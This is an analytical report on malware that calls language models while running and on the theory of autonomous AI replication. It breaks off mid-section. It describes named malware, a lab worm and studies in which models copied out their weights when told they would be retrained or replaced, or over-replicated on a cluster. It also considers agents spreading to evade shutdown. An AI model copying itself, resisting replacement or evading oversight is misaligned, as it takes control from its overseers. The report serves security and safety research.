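# Practical constraints on software that carries or calls its own AI agent

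## How software can use a language model, and what each way depends on

Runtime-LLM malware is malicious software that queries a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, while it runs. Security researchers have been finding such programs since 2025, and over the same period laboratories have built contained prototypes that copy a language model from one computer to the next. Both are relevant to autonomous replication, the possibility that an AI system could set up working copies of itself on new machines without human help. Conventional malware needs little more than a computer that will execute it, but a program that relies on a language model also needs either gigabytes of model data and a powerful chip to run it, or access to a model running on someone else's hardware.

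### Weights, inference and access

A language model is essentially a very long list of numbers. Developers set these numbers by training, in which software repeatedly adjusts them against examples until the model's outputs are good. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses "parameters" for all the numbers a model learns in training and "weights" for those that set the strength of the connections in its network. Nearly all parameters are weights, so in practice people use the two words interchangeably. Inference is running the trained model on an input to get an output. It does not change the weights, and a copy of the weights file works exactly as well as the original.

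Whoever holds that file controls the model. Many companies keep the weights of their strongest models to themselves and sell access over the internet. With such a hosted model, the customer's software sends text to the provider, whose computers do the inference and send text back. Each request carries an API key, a secret string that identifies the customer and that the provider can cancel. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. It becomes a local model when it runs on the same machine or network as the software that uses it, and then there is no key for anyone to cancel. Several companies also host open-weight models, and software that uses one through such a company still depends on a key.

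Inference consists mostly of multiplications that a chip can do side by side. Graphics processing units (GPUs), which engineers first designed for computer graphics, are good at this. A GPU has its own memory, and a model runs fast only if its weights fit there. The size of a model follows from two numbers:

**parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8 = bytes**

The formula divides by 8 because a byte is eight bits. Developers commonly release models at 16 bits per parameter, so a model with 27 billion parameters takes 27 billion × 16 ÷ 8 = 54 billion bytes, or 54 GB. A high-end consumer card such as Nvidia's RTX 4090 has 24 GB. Quantization stores each parameter less precisely, in fewer bits. At 4 bits, the same model takes 13.5 GB, which fits on the card. Real file sizes are close to what the formula gives. *Gemma 3 QAT Models* (Willison, 2025) quotes Google's figures for the 27-billion-parameter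 Gemma 3 as 54 GB at 16 bits and 14.1 GB at 4 bits.

Memory has to hold both the model's weights and a cache of the text it has processed so far, which grows with the length of that text. The University of Virginia's *Gemma 3 Memory Requirements* lists a total of 17.6 GB for a 27-billion-parameter model at 4 bits with the shortest text it considers, and 61 GB with the longest. In *Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering*, García-Carrasco, Sanchis and colleagues (2026) were limited by the size of the cache on an RTX 4090. One 24-billion-parameter model would have needed 10.9 GB for its cache alone at the text length they wanted, so they had to use a shorter length. An agent that works for hours accumulates a lot of text, so a model that fits on a graphics card when it starts may not fit later.

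Using fewer bits can also reduce accuracy, by an amount that depends on the model and the task. García-Carrasco and colleagues ran three small models at both 16 and 4 bits on data-processing tasks and found no difference they could distinguish from chance. *Quantization Inflates Reasoning* (2026) reports drops of mostly under 4 points on reasoning tests for a 30-billion-parameter model at 4 bits, but a large drop on competition mathematics for a 4-billion-parameter model. Developers can reduce the loss by simulating the compression during training, as Yvinec and Culliton describe in *Gemma 3 QAT Models* (2025). Google's *Gemma 4 QAT models* reports using the same method for Gemma 4, whose smallest version takes about 1 GB in a format meant for phones.

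An average score can hide damage that matters to software running unattended. In *Flat Score, Amplified Failures*, Jang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested models as customer-service agents that had to call software tools. One 31-billion-parameter model's final score barely moved when it was compressed from 16 bits to 4 (66.7% against 65.4%), but the share of its calls naming a tool it did not have rose from 19.5% to 38.3%. The score held because the test allows up to ten failed calls per conversation. When Jang and colleagues counted only successes with at most two failed calls, the gap between the 16-bit and 4-bit versions widened from 1.3 points to 16.7. Compression mostly increased errors that a model was already making; a rival 27-billion-parameter model, which rarely made this mistake at 16 bits, hardly changed.

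### Agent harnesses and worms

A language model on its own produces only text. To act on a computer, it needs an agent harness, the ordinary software around a model that gives it tools and memory and carries out the actions its text specifies (Bengio and colleagues call this scaffolding). García-Carrasco and colleagues built a deliberately small harness with five tools, which read a file, write a file, edit a file, run a command and submit the result. At each turn, the model emits at most one tool call, as text. The harness checks the call, executes it and returns the result as the model's next input. The loop continues until the model submits or hits a limit. Much of the agent's success depends on this feedback. One 4-billion-parameter model passed 12.0% of attempts when it had to give its whole answer at once, and 77.3% inside the loop.

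A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another without a person's help. In May 2017, the WannaCry worm infected more than 300,000 Windows computers within days and encrypted their files for ransom. It got in through a flaw for which a patch had been available for months. Its program file was 3.64 MB.

A 27-billion-parameter model at 4 bits per parameter is about 3,700 times as large as WannaCry's file. Over a connection of 100 megabits per second, the file transfers in about a third of a second and the model's weights in 18 minutes. But a model might make a worm more flexible. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) point out that every worm so far has shipped with a fixed set of flaws to exploit, so patching those flaws has been enough to interrupt its spread. A worm that uses a model could work out a separate attack for each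 machine it reaches.

### What does not count as runtime-LLM malware

News coverage often calls very different things "AI malware". *A double-edged bleeding edge*, from the security company Sophos, sorts malicious uses of AI by how much the AI does and when it does it. The timing matters most for working out what could limit such software.

Criminals can use a model to write malware that runs without one. Unit 42, the research arm of the security firm Palo Alto Networks, gives the example of FunkSec in *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026). FunkSec is a ransomware program that several researchers believe its makers wrote partly with an LLM. Unit 42 found seven versions that the developers had built within six days, a pace that suggests machine help. But a finished copy of FunkSec neither contains nor contacts a model, so a provider that closed the developers' account would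 slow the next version without affecting copies already released. Unit 42 concludes that AI changes how malicious code is written, not how it executes. This is right for FunkSec but fits less well when a program gets its commands from a model during the attack, since those commands do not exist until the model returns them.

In other attacks, a person directs an AI agent that runs outside the victim's network. The most complete case Sophos cites is GTG-1002, a Chinese state-sponsored campaign that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, disclosed in November 2025. The operators ran Anthropic's coding agent on a computer equipped with security-testing tools and used it to target about thirty organisations. The agent chose many of the steps, but people set the direction. Runtime-LLM malware, by contrast, has to keep working on its own on an infected machine, and it can reach a model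 in three ways.

| What must be in place | Program calls a hosted model | Program uses an AI tool or model already on the machine | Program carries or downloads its own weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid key | The attacker's own, or a stolen one | The victim's existing login, if the tool uses a hosted model | None |
| Network path | To the provider, for every query | To the provider, unless the model is local | To fetch the weights, or to reach another infected machine that runs them |
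| Memory and computing power | Almost none | Almost none beyond what the victim has already installed | Enough for weights and cache, on at least some machines |
| Model that complies | Subject to refusals and to the provider's monitoring | Subject to the same, and to the tool's own permissions | Subject only to refusals trained into the weights |
| Output that runs | Needed | Needed, from a model the attacker did not choose | Needed, usually from a smaller model |

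### Calling a hosted model

Here the malicious program is small. It contains an API key and plain-language instructions, sends the instructions to a model provider, and executes what comes back. The victim's computer needs no special hardware, and the model can be far larger than one that would fit on it. *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (Google Threat Intelligence Group, 2025) describes a program of this type that Russian state hackers used against Ukraine. The program probably used stolen keys to reach its model, and it ran the returned commands without checking them.

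The key is the weakest part of that exchange, because when the provider cancels it, every copy of the program that carries it stops getting answers. *LLM-Enabled Malware In the Wild*, a talk by Delamotte and Bernadett-Shapiro of the security firm SentinelOne, treats the keys and instructions embedded in the code as a basic flaw in how attackers currently build these programs. Security Affairs, in *Researchers expose MalTerminal, an LLM-enabled malware pioneer*, also concludes from SentinelOne's work that the embedded keys give the malware its power and make it fragile. The infected machine must also be able to reach the provider, which an isolated network or a strict firewall prevents, and the provider must still serve the model that the code names.

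The model also has to comply with the program's requests. Providers train their models to refuse harmful requests, and they can tighten that training after an attack has begun. Google says that after finding an experimental program that called its Gemini model, it disabled the associated accounts and strengthened both the model and its classifiers (filters that flag misuse). The program's author cannot easily adapt it to such changes on machines that are already infected. Even if the model complies, it may return a command that does not work on the computer running the program. A program that executes output blindly cannot read the error message and try again, as a person would, unless its author has built a harness that returns the error to the model.

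### Using an AI tool already on the machine

Many software developers now have AI assistants on their computers that can read files and run commands. Malware that infects one of these computers can give the assistant instructions. Google Threat Intelligence Group found a credential stealer doing this in 2025. Besides collecting the login tokens it was written to look for, it used AI command-line tools on the infected computer to search for other secrets.

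Malware that uses an AI assistant already on the victim's machine doesn't need the attacker's own key. If the assistant uses a hosted model, the requests go out under the victim's account, and to the provider they look like a paying customer's tool searching that customer's own files. Suspending the account would stop the misuse on only one machine, whereas cancelling a key shared by every infection would stop it on all of them. Defenders on the machine itself can do more than the provider, because they can restrict what the assistant may read or run without approval.

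An attacker's program can use a model this way only where somebody has installed a suitable tool, logged in and given it enough permission, and the program has to use whichever model it finds. Those limits may be acceptable for stealing developers' passwords. A worm, however, would lose access to its model on the first machine without an assistant, unless it could keep querying one elsewhere.

### Carrying or downloading the weights

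Software that brings its own model needs neither a provider nor a model already on the victim's machine. Sophos described malware with an embedded model as still theoretical, to its knowledge, and gave size as the main obstacle. Its example is llamafile, a Mozilla tool that packs a model and the software to run it into one executable file. A ready-made version is just under 4 GB, which is the size limit for Windows executables. By the size formula, a 4 GB file can hold at most 8 billion parameters at 4 bits each, and fewer once the rest of the file's contents are counted. Larger models have to be delivered as separate data, and the infected machine then needs enough disk space and memory for them, as well as working inference software.

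Sophos was writing about attacks by criminals and states. Guan and colleagues have built the arrangement in the laboratory, as a prototype worm confined to an isolated virtual network. Its open-weight model runs on a single GPU. When the worm takes over a machine that has a suitable GPU, it installs a copy of the model there. Machines without one, including small internet-connected devices, run only the harness and send their queries to an infected machine that has the model. So only some of the machines need enough memory for the model. The worm still depends on a network connection, but that connection now runs between infected computers, so a network's owner can cut it but an outside provider can't.

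Guan and colleagues argue that refusals and rate limits on commercial platforms are irrelevant to such a worm. They are right about any safeguard a provider runs on its own servers. An open-weight model can still refuse requests if its developers trained it to, but the developers cannot update a copy that someone has downloaded.

A model that fits on one GPU is usually weaker than a hosted one, so it is harder to get output that runs. The failings Guan and colleagues list for models of this size include writing code with syntax errors, repeating attacks that have already failed, and confusing which connection leads to which machine. Their harness compensates by supplying technical facts the model lacks and recording discoveries outside the model's limited context. The worm must therefore also install the harness and everything it depends on before a new copy can do anything.

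## What the theory of autonomous replication assumes

Guan and colleagues' worm copies itself because people designed it to. The theory of autonomous replication is older than any such prototype and starts from the broader question of what abilities an AI system would need to survive and multiply with nobody running it. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, gave an influential answer in 2023.

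### Four abilities

Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, call the threat "autonomous replication and adaptation", or ARA. A system is capable of ARA to the extent that it can do four things by itself:

- earn an income, legally (as a freelancer, say) or by committing crimes online
- turn that income, or anything else it controls, into more computing power
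- install its own weights and agent harness on new systems, and improve itself
- recognise when a strategy is failing and try another

The last of these separates ARA from an ordinary worm such as WannaCry, which could not look for another way into a patched machine.

Kinniment and colleagues leave escape off the list. They do not require that a system be able to steal its own weights, because they wanted a threshold that would still be useful after someone had leaked or stolen them. In that situation, the system may already have access to its weights, and malicious people could fine-tune the model (train it further) to bring out more of its abilities. An open-weight model is in that situation from the day it is released.

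Kinniment and colleagues worry mainly that nobody could put a limit on what such a system might do. A developer can test what one copy of a model does in an afternoon, but it is much harder to test what a million copies could do in several years, especially if they spend what they earn on running faster, fine-tuning themselves or training successors. At that scale, even crude activities such as ransomware and blackmail could do serious harm. This argument is about uncertainty, and it doesn't show that the copies would do any of these things or that people would fail to stop them. Kinniment and colleagues apply it both to systems that people deploy to cause harm and to systems that cause harm by themselves. The agents they tested in 2023 completed only the easiest of twelve tasks, and they judged these agents far from capable of autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA).

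Anthropic adopted a version of ARA that put more weight on attack. It included exploiting software vulnerabilities and deceiving humans, according to *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025). This matters because a system that can break into computers does not have to earn money to rent them.

### From weights to a population

In November 2024, METR turned these abilities into a scenario in *The Rogue Replication Threat Model*. A model's weights get out, and agents running on those weights earn money, buy computing power to run more agents, and avoid shutdown. "Rogue" means that no person controls them. METR found no decisive barrier to this scenario. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) describes METR's work as treating agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a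 distinct class of threat.

That finding is weaker than it may sound, because an obstacle can stop most attempts without being decisive, and several in a row can stop nearly all of them. If each of the four steps succeeded half the time, one attempt in sixteen would get through. But the steps are not like independent coin tosses, because the weights need to get out only once, and a population that has already grown can lose many copies and recover.

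**Getting the weights out.** Air and colleagues point out that a rogue frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) would have to copy its weights out of its developer's computers or recreate them. An open-weight model doesn't face this obstacle because its weights are already public, but it is usually weaker, which makes every later step harder.

**Earning money.** Air and colleagues estimate that renting one Nvidia A100, a datacentre GPU that can run a 27-billion-parameter model, costs $1–2 an hour, or roughly $9,000 to $18,000 a year if it runs continuously. Running a 122-billion-parameter model on two of the newer H100s would cost $5–8 an hour, or roughly $44,000 to $70,000 a year. A population of agents on rented hardware can grow only if each copy earns more than it costs. An agent that made $3 an hour on a $1.50 machine could pay for itself and one more copy. But the copies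 would compete for the same freelance jobs or victims, so sources of income that support a hundred copies might not support a hundred thousand.

**Obtaining computing power.** Agents can rent machines or break into them. If they rent, the cloud company can close their account, much as a model provider can cancel a program's API key. Breaking in avoids rental fees and the risk of a closed account, but the agents then have to find machines that are both vulnerable and powerful enough to run the model.

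**Avoiding shutdown.** Air and colleagues note that once agents have spread, defenders have to disable every copy. Zhou and Freeman (2026) make the same point in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* about a model that spreads across household devices such as Android TV boxes, where there is no central place to switch it off. They also expect such a model to spread slowly, taking days to double its numbers. It survives only if it spreads faster than defenders remove it. A population that would otherwise double every three days shrinks if defenders clear half of the infected machines every two days.

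The last two steps are in tension. Copies are hardest to shut down when they run on many small machines with many owners, but the strongest models need expensive hardware, much of it in datacentres whose operators can see what is running and turn it off. METR's scenario is most plausible for agents that can earn enough money to sustain themselves while running on hardware so common that they are hard to find. How close small models are to that point is largely an empirical question.

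### Worms that people release and agents that spread by themselves

Air and colleagues distinguish two threats that lead to similar populations of copies. In the first, a person deliberately releases an AI worm, supplies its goal, model and first machine, and can fix it when it breaks. States and criminal groups already have reasons to want such a tool, including espionage and keeping access to networks after defenders respond. In the second, an AI agent starts replicating on its own initiative, with no one to supply a goal, model or first machine, or to fix it.

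The rogue agent faces extra barriers because it must get hold of its weights and, if it is one of the most capable models, may need specialised hardware and much more of it. Air and colleagues expect these barriers to fall as small open-weight models improve. They add that a capable system might get round them by distillation, which trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one, or by running a different model.

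Those substitutes suit a human attacker better than a rogue agent. An attacker doesn't care which model runs the worm as long as it works. But if an agent spreads to preserve its own goals, and those goals are a product of its weights, installing another model preserves much less. In Air and colleagues' experiments, the closed models, from the Claude and GPT families, had no access to their own weights, so they installed copies of Qwen, an open-weight family from the Chinese company Alibaba. Those runs test whether a model can hack a machine and set up another model there, which is most of what a worm's author would want. They are weaker evidence that Claude or GPT could replicate itself. However, an agent can pass instructions and memory files to a different model, so its project might continue even if its own model did not.

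The boundary can also shift after release. A worm's author may lose the ability to recall it, and from then on nobody controls the copies, although a person chose what they do. This is one reason to study malware even if the main worry is rogue agents.

### What runtime-LLM malware can test

Several of the theory's assumptions concern practical obstacles that malware also faces. When a malicious program calls a hosted model, its history shows how long the provider left the access open. A program that carried its own weights would show how many of the machines attackers reach have enough memory to run them, though so far this has been tried only in laboratory prototypes. Security firms learn how easy the model's traffic and files are to spot. All these programs also need model output that works without anyone correcting it, which is a small part of the reliability that ARA requires.

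Success is stronger evidence than failure. If one program keeps its access for months, keeping access is possible, at least under those conditions. A failure may reflect only the programmer's carelessness, as it might with the Russian program that ran its model's commands unchecked. Researchers also study only the programs that somebody caught. Any that escaped notice are missing from the record, which makes detection look easier than it is by an amount nobody can measure.

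Malware gives little evidence about the other assumptions. The attacker pays for the model or steals a key, so the program never has to support itself. The program uses a model that the public or paying customers can already reach, so it does not test whether weights could leave a developer's computers. Many such programs would provide a lot of evidence about how far a rogue agent might get, but none about whether a model would try to spread without being told to, because a person chose the target and wrote the instructions.

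### Tests of inclination

Most replication experiments deliberately don't measure whether a model is inclined to replicate. When an agent refused a task in Kinniment and colleagues' tests, a human overseer replaced the refusal with a statement that the agent would go ahead, and the model continued from there. One of their agents had standing instructions that gave it the ultimate goal of controlling as many resources as possible. This is a sensible way to measure ability, but it doesn't show what the model would have done unasked.

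Zhang, Yu and colleagues (*Dive into the Agent Matrix*, 2025) tried to directly measure models' inclination to replicate. They placed 21 models as agents on a cluster of computers managed by Kubernetes, software that runs a service as an adjustable number of identical copies. None of their instructions mentioned replication. In a load-balancing task, they told the agent to keep its own load healthy by watching its request queue and response times, and to take "appropriate measures" if either became unhealthy. They also ran variants that forbade the agent to consume cluster resources and that warned it that failure would lead to its shutdown and replacement. In an availability task, they told the agent to keep its service running while an automated process removed instances of it.

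Each model had ten runs per condition. For four of the models, the table shows the number of runs in which the agent made at least one copy, followed by the number in which it made more copies than the task required. Zhang and colleagues call making these extra copies overuse. Qwen3-32B ran with its step-by-step reasoning switched off.

| What the model was told | o4-mini | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude Sonnet 4 | Qwen3-32B |
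|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the load healthy | 9 / 6 | 10 / 0 | 10 / 0 | 10 / 10 |
| Same, but do not consume cluster resources | 2 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 10 / 0 | 9 / 7 |
| Same ban, plus shutdown for failure | 3 / 2 | 0 / 0 | 10 / 0 | 9 / 7 |
| Keep the service available as instances disappear | 10 / 3 | 7 / 7 | 10 / 9 | 10 / 4 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that over half of the models show a pronounced tendency toward uncontrolled replication under operational pressure, and that a threat of shutdown can bring replication back despite a ban. The evidence for the second claim is thin. With o4-mini, the threat raised the number of runs with any copy from two to three, and the number with overuse from none to two. Zhang and colleagues also write that the Claude models stopped replicating entirely under the ban, but only Claude 3.7 Sonnet did. In their results, Claude Sonnet 4 made copies in all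 ten runs, though never more than the task needed.

A bigger problem is what counts as replication. A human operator would normally add instances to an overloaded service. In the availability task, the agent had to create a separate deployment that the automated process would not shrink to succeed. The closed models ran on their developers' servers throughout, so a new "replica" of Claude was another copy of the program that called Claude, and no weights moved. The laboratory's earlier report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), defines the intent to replicate as a decision "based on perceived system states rather than an external command". An ordinary program that adds servers when traffic rises would come close to meeting that definition. Zhang and colleagues did find that many models use a permitted tool with too little restraint, which could be costly on a real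 cluster but falls short of leaving an owner's control.

The February 2026 update of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same availability instruction and reports nearly the same results as Zhang and colleagues, so it should not count as a second, independent finding. Eleven of the 21 models overused at least once. For Qwen3-32B, Liu and colleagues report seven runs of overuse without reasoning and four with it. Zhang and colleagues report the reverse, but their own risk scores fit Liu and colleagues' version. None of the models in this test is newer than mid-2025, although the report covers newer ones elsewhere.

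Liu and colleagues' logs help explain why overuse happens. In one run, Claude 3.7 Sonnet created a stable backup of its service, which should have finished the job. It then checked the original, found it still shrinking, and created another backup. Liu and colleagues attribute the extra backup to the agent misjudging whether the task was complete, so an agent can evidently make surplus copies without any drive to multiply.

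Other experiments come closer to the rogue case, because copying went against what the developer planned. Air and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which Greenblatt and colleagues trained Claude 3 Opus on documents indicating that it would be retrained to comply with harmful requests. Given the opportunity, the model copied out its weights in 35–80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in a control condition. Air and colleagues also cite Meinke and colleagues, who found that frontier models sometimes tried to copy their weights to another server when told they would be replaced. Both results depended on a specific trigger. Air and colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has seen no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its evaluations, even as measured ability rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025.

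Air and colleagues accept that current systems may have no lasting motivation to replicate, but doubt this will remain true. Developers increasingly train agents to pursue goals over long periods, and an agent with almost any long-term goal does better if it survives and controls more resources. On this argument, self-preservation could emerge without anyone training for it. This is a reason to expect some pressure toward self-preservation, but the argument does not establish how strong that pressure would be or whether developers could train it away. The institute's finding is reassuring about the models and situations it tested, but models have changed a good deal since then.

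### Thresholds in company policies

AI companies once treated replication as a reason to hold back a model. Anthropic's voluntary *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) was first issued in September 2023. The first version matched capability levels to required safeguards, and Anthropic committed to pause development if it could not put those safeguards in place in time, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, GovAI's analysis of the policy's history. Autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA) was one of the triggers for a stricter set of safeguards called ASL-3.

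In version 2.0, in October 2024, Anthropic replaced that trigger with a "checkpoint". If a model reached it, Anthropic would test the model further and speed up its preparation of stronger safeguards, but ASL-3 would no longer follow automatically. Anthropic explained that it had wanted some threshold while it worked out what the threats were, and that it now believed ARA, at the levels it had first considered, did not call for ASL-3. Version 3.0, in February 2026, rewrote the whole policy and, as Air and colleagues note, dropped replication from the ASL-3 thresholds.

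Version 3.4, which took effect in July 2026, does not bring it back. Two of its four thresholds concern chemical and biological weapons, and one concerns the automation of research. The fourth, which is the closest to rogue replication, covers misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, but it describes sabotage by systems that an organisation relies on and trusts with sensitive assets. An agent running on rented or hijacked machines doesn't fit that description. OpenAI made a similar change in version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, in 2025. Air and colleagues report that it moved replication from a "tracked" category to a "research" one, so the capability no longer holds up a release.

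Both companies relaxed their rules even as measured ability was rising. Anthropic's explanation is coherent, since being able to replicate does not by itself make a system dangerous. But Kinniment and colleagues wanted the threshold because danger becomes hard to bound once a system passes it, and judging early levels of ARA tolerable does not address that concern. Restoring the thresholds would help only with models that have not yet been released, not with the open-weight models that people have already downloaded.

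## Malicious programs that have called a model while running

In July 2025, Ukraine's computer emergency response team, CERT-UA, reported an attack on government bodies that used LAMEHUG, a program that got its commands from a language model. Researchers have since described at least eight more programs that call a model or contain code for doing so. Google lists only two of the nine, LAMEHUG and QUIETVAULT, as seen in real operations with the AI feature included. The rest are experiments, research prototypes, programs with no confirmed victim, or programs with the AI feature switched off.

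### LAMEHUG

CERT-UA uncovered the LAMEHUG campaign on 10 July, according to Resilience Media, and published *UAC-0001 cyberattacks on the security and defense sector using the LAMEHUG software* (2025) a week later. The attackers posed as a ministry representative from a compromised email account and attached the program in an archive file. *APT28 Targets Security and Defence Sector with AI-Powered Software* (2025), from SSSCIP, the state agency that runs CERT-UA, attributes the activity with moderate confidence to APT28, a hacking group controlled by Russian special services. Google Threat Intelligence Group, which calls the program PROMPTSTEAL, names APT28 without that qualification and says this was the first time it had seen malware query a language model in a live operation.

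LAMEHUG used Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model that Alibaba tuned for programming. The Hacker News (2025) quotes CERT-UA as saying that the program reached the model through Hugging Face, a company that distributes and hosts open-weight models. LAMEHUG sent the model fixed descriptions of what it needed and ran the Windows commands that came back. The commands gathered details of the computer and its network and collected documents from the user's folders. The program then sent everything to a server the attackers controlled.

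These are routine jobs for malware, and a programmer could have written the same commands in advance. The likely benefit of using a model was that the commands did not appear in the file, where antivirus software might recognise them. But it also added ways for the malware to fail. An ordinary document stealer needs a server to receive the files. LAMEHUG also needed a working Hugging Face key, a connection to Hugging Face from inside a government network, and commands that were right first time, because it had no way to correct them.

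The model's weights were public, but LAMEHUG could hardly have run the model on its victims' machines. At 4 bits per parameter, a 32-billion-parameter model takes 16 GB of memory, more than the graphics hardware in most office computers has.

LAMEHUG was aimed at real targets, but SSSCIP does not say how many recipients opened the attachment, how often the model returned usable commands or how many documents the attackers got. Google later found newer samples with changes to the code and to how the program communicated with its operators. This continued development is weak evidence that the program worked.

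### QUIETVAULT

QUIETVAULT, the credential stealer mentioned earlier, targets software developers. It looks for their login tokens for GitHub, where they store code, and NPM, a public registry of JavaScript packages. It also uses AI tools on the victim's own computer to search for further secrets, and it puts what it steals in a publicly accessible GitHub repository. In its November 2025 report, Google Threat Intelligence Group marked QUIETVAULT as observed in operations.

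QUIETVAULT loses little on a computer without a usable AI tool, because ordinary code steals the GitHub and NPM tokens. LAMEHUG, by contrast, would collect nothing without its model. An attacker who makes the model optional avoids most of the constraints of using one, but gets only occasional help from it.

### MalTerminal, PROMPTFLUX and HONESTCUE

MalTerminal may be older than either of these. Delamotte and Bernadett-Shapiro found it by searching a year of uploads to VirusTotal, a website where people submit suspicious files for checking, and presented it in 2025 as potentially the earliest known malware of this kind. They do not report any attack that used it. MalTerminal used GPT-4, a hosted model from OpenAI, to generate malicious code while it ran. It depends on an embedded key and on OpenAI continuing to serve a model from 2023, so it will eventually stop working even if no one detects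 it.

Google Threat Intelligence Group found PROMPTFLUX, a Windows script that hides behind a fake installer, in early June 2025. Its file names suggest that the author wanted money and did not target particular victims. PROMPTFLUX used Google's Gemini to rewrite its code so that antivirus software would not recognise it. One version contained instructions to do this every hour.

The summary of Google Threat Intelligence Group's report describes programs that already generate scripts and disguise their own code while running, but the report's detailed account of PROMPTFLUX describes a more limited program. In the samples with the original design, the malware's author had disabled the function that would replace the program with its rewritten version. The code also capped the number of calls to Gemini, and the program could not break into a computer or network. Google judged that PROMPTFLUX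 was still in development or testing, and disabled the accounts involved.

PROMPTFLUX needed a valid Gemini key, and each rewritten version had to contain that same key. The code requested whichever release of the model was current, so retiring one release would not have stopped it, though it might stop MalTerminal. Hourly rewriting also requires high reliability, so a model that is usually right may not be good enough for software that modifies itself unattended. If 99% of rewrites produced a working program and any failure ended that copy, about 79% of copies would survive a day and 18% a week. At 95%, only 29% would survive the first day. These success rates are hypothetical, since nobody has published one for PROMPTFLUX.

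HONESTCUE, which Google first saw in September 2025, uses a model for a smaller task. It is a downloader, a program that fetches and starts other malware, but it gets the code for that step from Gemini and runs it instead of containing the code itself. Google Threat Intelligence Group notes that the request isn't malicious in itself, since plenty of legitimate software downloads and opens files. Little in the request would therefore trigger a refusal from a model trained to refuse harmful ones. Refusals are less of an obstacle than they would be for a program that openly requested ransomware, but HONESTCUE still needs Gemini to return working code.

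Google has not linked HONESTCUE to any known group. One account submitted all the samples to VirusTotal, each slightly different from the last, which looks like a developer checking whether antivirus products would catch each version. Google concluded that one person or a small group was probably behind it and had reached the proof-of-concept stage.

Even first-hand accounts of these programs can conflict. In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group wrote that HONESTCUE used Gemini to disguise and modify its own code in VBScript, a Windows scripting language. In its February report, the group wrote that HONESTCUE requested C# code for a different purpose, and contrasted it with PROMPTFLUX, which did modify itself. The February account is probably correct, because it is much more detailed and the May description closely matches what Google had written about PROMPTFLUX six months earlier.

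### PromptSpy

The Slovak security company ESET announced PromptSpy in February 2026 as the first known Android malware to use generative AI while running. Its main purpose is conventional remote access, which lets its operators see a victim's screen and control the phone. It impersonates a bank and seems to target people in Argentina. However, ESET (2026) had not seen it on any of its customers' devices and says it may be a proof of concept.

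PromptSpy uses Gemini to stay open. Android phones let users pin an app in the list of recently used apps, which makes it harder to close, but the steps differ between manufacturers and Android versions. PromptSpy sends Gemini a description of what is on the screen, and Gemini returns the next tap or swipe. Using a model is easier to justify here than in LAMEHUG, because a model can read screens the malware's author did not anticipate, where a fixed script would fail.

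PromptSpy also gives the model feedback, which LAMEHUG did not. Google Threat Intelligence Group found that it repeatedly sends the model a goal and the current state of the screen, so the model can base its next instruction on the result of the last one. PromptSpy is therefore a small agent harness that runs on the victim's phone and uses a model on Google's servers.

Google and ESET differ on how much this harness can do. ESET describes the model and the prompt as fixed in the code. Google agrees that the main instructions are fixed, but found that another part of the program supplies the goal, and infers that its developers designed the harness to handle a wider range of tasks. Google also presents PromptSpy as a sign that malware is beginning to act without human supervision. The screen-reading loop does act that way, but the program as a whole exists to give people control of a phone.

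PromptSpy's operators can replace its Gemini key through their own server, so cancelling one key would interrupt the AI feature only until they supplied another. The program then depends on that server staying up. If Gemini became unavailable altogether, PromptSpy would lose its method of pinning itself, but the operators could still control the phone remotely. Google says it has disabled the assets associated with the activity.

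### CLOSEDQUORUM

Most malware that receives commands during an attack gets them from a command-and-control server, a computer that the attackers run. In September 2026, Cisco's security research group, Talos, described a Windows program that gets its commands from language models instead. To Talos's knowledge, it is the first publicly documented Windows program of this type (Fetterman, 2026, *The Closed Quorum*). Talos found it through CAIRN, its project for tracking malware that incorporates AI.

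CLOSEDQUORUM is designed to steal passwords and cryptocurrency wallets. It queries up to four hosted models in turn (DeepSeek, Qwen, Mistral and Gemini). Each votes on what the program should do next, and the program carries out the action with the most votes. Fetterman says that it needs no continuing commands from a person and that the voting gives a person no role.

Fetterman describes CLOSEDQUORUM's design as reducing one phase of an attack to a limited set of choices, from which the models select. Picking an option takes much less skill than writing working code, so a weak or unreliable model is less of a problem. But CLOSEDQUORUM can choose only among actions that its author provided. It could not work out a new way into a machine, which Guan and colleagues' laboratory worm is meant to do.

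Using four models also makes the program less dependent on any one company. TechSpot's *Researchers found malware that uses four different AI chatbots to run itself* (2026) reports that it can continue without one of the four. It still needs at least one provider to accept its key and answer. That may be harder to sustain without an operator, because a program that takes no instructions from people has only the keys it was built with, whereas PromptSpy's operators can send it a new one.

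Nobody outside the project is known to have seen CLOSEDQUORUM work. Fetterman's team used static analysis, examining the code without running it, to work out how the program makes decisions. They could not observe a complete run because the public version contained placeholders instead of keys. Development versions showed that the author could insert real keys when building the program. Evidence in the file linked the developer to posts on payment-card fraud forums, which makes an academic experiment unlikely. But Talos has no confirmation that anyone deployed the malware, a caveat also prominent in Decipher's *Researchers Find Windows Malware With Autonomous C2 Functionality* (2026).

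### The mistake over PromptLock

In late August 2025, ESET announced that it had found the first AI-powered ransomware, which it named PromptLock. Samples had appeared on VirusTotal. SecurityWeek reports that the program used gpt-oss:20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, to write scripts during an attack. Google later said these scripts could survey a computer's files, copy data out and encrypt files on both Windows and Linux.

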